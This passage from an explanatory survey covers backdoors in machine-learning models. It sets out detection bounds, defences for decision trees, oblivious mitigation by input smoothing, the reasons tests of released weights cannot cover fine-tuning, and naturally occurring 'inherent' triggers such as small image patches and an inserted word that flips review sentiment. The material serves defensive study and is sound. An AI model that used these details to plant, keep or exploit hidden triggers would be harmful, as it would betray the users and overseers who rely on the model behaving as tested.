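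The earlier impossibility result doesn't apply to this game because the defender has a particular input to examine. The trigger also has to be random, because if attackers could choose it, the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles, and nothing would distinguish the altered one. Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so the positive results don't directly cover them.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is:

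max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

The VC dimension, VC(F), is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way, and it largely determines how many examples a learner needs. Θ hides a constant factor, so defence works when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is easier to catch, because a function that differs from f at x* but almost nowhere else has to be unusual for its class.

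The defender trains new learners on the suspect model's answers. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. If a learner is trained on about 200,000 random inputs, the chance that its sample includes a changed answer is at most 20%. If the sample includes none, the learner will usually predict the answer the model would give for x* without the backdoor. The defender trains many learners on separate samples and flags x* if most of their predictions differ from the suspect model's answer. With enough learners, the chance of error is provably at most about 3 × 100 / 200,000, or 0.15%.

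The general version of this strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a class has an efficient defence whenever an efficient algorithm can learn it from examples. The converse fails, at least in a model of computation where every program can query a shared random function, because some classes there are easy to defend but hard to learn.

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every network. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof, but a malicious provider could use another method.

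Decision trees are a case where defence is much cheaper than learning. A tree asks yes-or-no questions until the input reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth k receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of them. Suppose x* reaches depth a in the honest tree and depth b in the backdoored one. At least a share 2^−(a+b) of inputs reaches the same two leaves, and the trees disagree on all of them, so:

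2^−(a+b) ≤ ε

Because x* was chosen at random, a is probably small. If ε is tiny, b must therefore be large, so the defender only has to check how deep the input goes in the tree. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one ordinary input in a billion reaches depth 40. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the function computed its output, and they say that examples are still scarce.

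### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can also try to cancel a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. The 2022 paper proposes adding random noise to each input many times and averaging the model's outputs. If the correct output changes smoothly as the input changes, this is guaranteed to cancel the effect of any trigger much smaller than the noise, though it also makes the model somewhat less accurate. The guarantee does not cover larger triggers.

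Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removal without detection to washing one's hands, which works whether or not there were germs on them. Their *mitigator* M takes a suspect model f and, in some versions, correctly labelled data from the real distribution D. In the strictest definition, M is secure if its output is almost the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplied:

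TV(M(f), G_D) ≤ a negligible amount

Here TV is the total variation distance, and G_D is a distribution of clean models that depends on D but not on f. The user can check the accuracy of f directly. The security assumption is that the correct labels follow a fairly simple rule, which the attacker can't influence.

| Correct labels are close to | What the user gets | Labelled data needed | Largest increase in error |
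|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function | A whole clean model | Yes | A constant factor |
| A linear function of n inputs | One prediction at a time | No | 20n times |
| A polynomial of degree d | One prediction at a time | No | About (nd²)ᵈ times, ignoring constants |

A Fourier-heavy function is a weighted sum of parities in which no weight is very small, where a parity records whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are switched on. The class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. If the suspect model is accurate enough, the mitigator can find all the important parities from its answers. The mitigator then re-estimates their weights from the labelled data, so the result doesn't depend on the attacker's choices.

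In the linear case, the mitigator predicts the output at an input x* without relying on the suspect model's output there. It queries the model at two random points on a line through x* and extends the line to x*. If the outputs are 3 at distance 1 from x* and 5 at distance 2 in the same direction, the prediction at x* is 1. Each point on its own is uniformly random, so the attacker can't have corrupted most of them, and taking the median of many repetitions removes the remaining outliers. This guarantee is weaker than the strict definition requires, because the attacker can still shift the prediction within a fixed margin.

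That margin is a serious limitation. With 1,000 inputs, the suspect model must be accurate to within 1/20,000 on most inputs to yield a prediction accurate to within 1 unit. The theorems also assume that inputs are spread uniformly, which photographs and text are not. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their 2024 results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real systems.

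### What tests of released weights leave open

No test of the released weights can guarantee good behaviour after every possible adaptation. Full fine-tuning can in principle turn any weights θ into any others θ′ of the same shape by adding the change Δ = θ′ − θ. Some adaptation would therefore put a backdoor into even a clean model, so any useful guarantee has to specify which adaptations it covers.

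As in the toy score, two models that behave identically before adaptation can differ afterwards, and a single ordinary training step can be enough. A model that multiplies its input x by two weights, w₁ and w₂, outputs zero for every input when the weights are (1, 0) or (0, 0), so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Suppose both versions are then trained to output 1 when x is 1, using one step of gradient descent on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.1. The weights (1, 0) become (1, 0.1), and that model now outputs 0.1x. The weights (0, 0) don't change, because both gradients are zero.

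A tester who reads the weights can see the difference and simulate the user's training. But each simulation covers only one choice of data and settings, and FAB's activation depended heavily on both. A mathematical bound could cover many adaptations by limiting how far the weights can move. It would also have to hold for every possible trigger, and a limit tight enough to keep every answer the same would prevent the user from teaching the model anything new.

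The theorems about reading weights also limit what a trial adaptation can reveal. If no efficient test can distinguish backdoored models from honest ones at release, none can do so after an efficient adaptation either. Otherwise, a tester could distinguish the released models by adapting them and then running the test. By the same reasoning, FAB's main form can't be undetectable in this sense, because fine-tuning a copy and asking it ordinary questions reveals the backdoor.

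The argument doesn't show that an undetectable backdoor still works after adaptation. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues left that question open for backdoors that can't be detected even by reading all the weights. They did prove that any network has a counterpart of similar size that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent never changes, whatever the training objective. A backdoor in such a network would persist through fine-tuning, but a user would notice that the weights hadn't changed. Fine-tuning also couldn't activate a dormant backdoor in such a network, and none of the theorems covers backdoors that fine-tuning activates.

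### Triggers in honest models

A model can have a working trigger even if nobody planted one. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examined 54 models from trusted sources, 40 for images and 14 for text, and found trigger-like weaknesses in all of them, 315 in total. The paper calls these weaknesses *inherent backdoors*.

Researchers searched for a change that would make a model, but not a person, mistake most inputs from one class, or from all classes, for a target class. They counted a change only if it was no larger than the trigger of a comparable planted backdoor. In a clean VGG16 from the official website of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused the model to classify 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as the target class. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. Adding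 the word "tomatoes" made a text model classify about 90% of positive film reviews as negative.

The total of 315 depends on a generous definition. One type of trigger replaces half the picture with part of another, which could change the right answer. The patch results are more convincing because, in each of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, patches worked on 76% to 96% of images. The training data seem to be the main reason these triggers work. When Tao and colleagues trained three models on different random subsets of the same data, a trigger found on one worked at least 80.9% of the time on the others.

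These results make "clean" ambiguous. All 54 models were presumably clean in the sense that nobody had tampered with them, but none was clean in the sense that no trigger works on it. Usually only the attacker knows a planted trigger, whereas anyone with the model and some suitable inputs can search for an inherent one. But the two kinds of weakness may be hard to tell apart with a detector.

The same ambiguity affects false alarms. Neural Cleanse found 24 of the inherent backdoors, ABS found 53 and Pixel Backdoor found 65, all of them patches. Each would be a false alarm for someone checking whether the provider planted a backdoor, but a useful warning for someone who wants to know whether a sticker could fool the model. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a planted backdoor, and a detector flags 95% of those models and 10% of the rest. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 95 with planted backdoors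 and 9,990 without, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have been tampered with.

A user who cares only about safety can try to remove the weakness whatever its origin. Fine-Pruning, which targets planted backdoors, hardly affected the inherent ones. *Model hardening*, which retrains a model on triggers found during training, worked better. In one CIFAR-10 model, it reduced the success rate of patch triggers from 94.99% to 26.93% and lowered accuracy from 93.07% to 91.04%. Triggers that replaced half the picture still worked every time.
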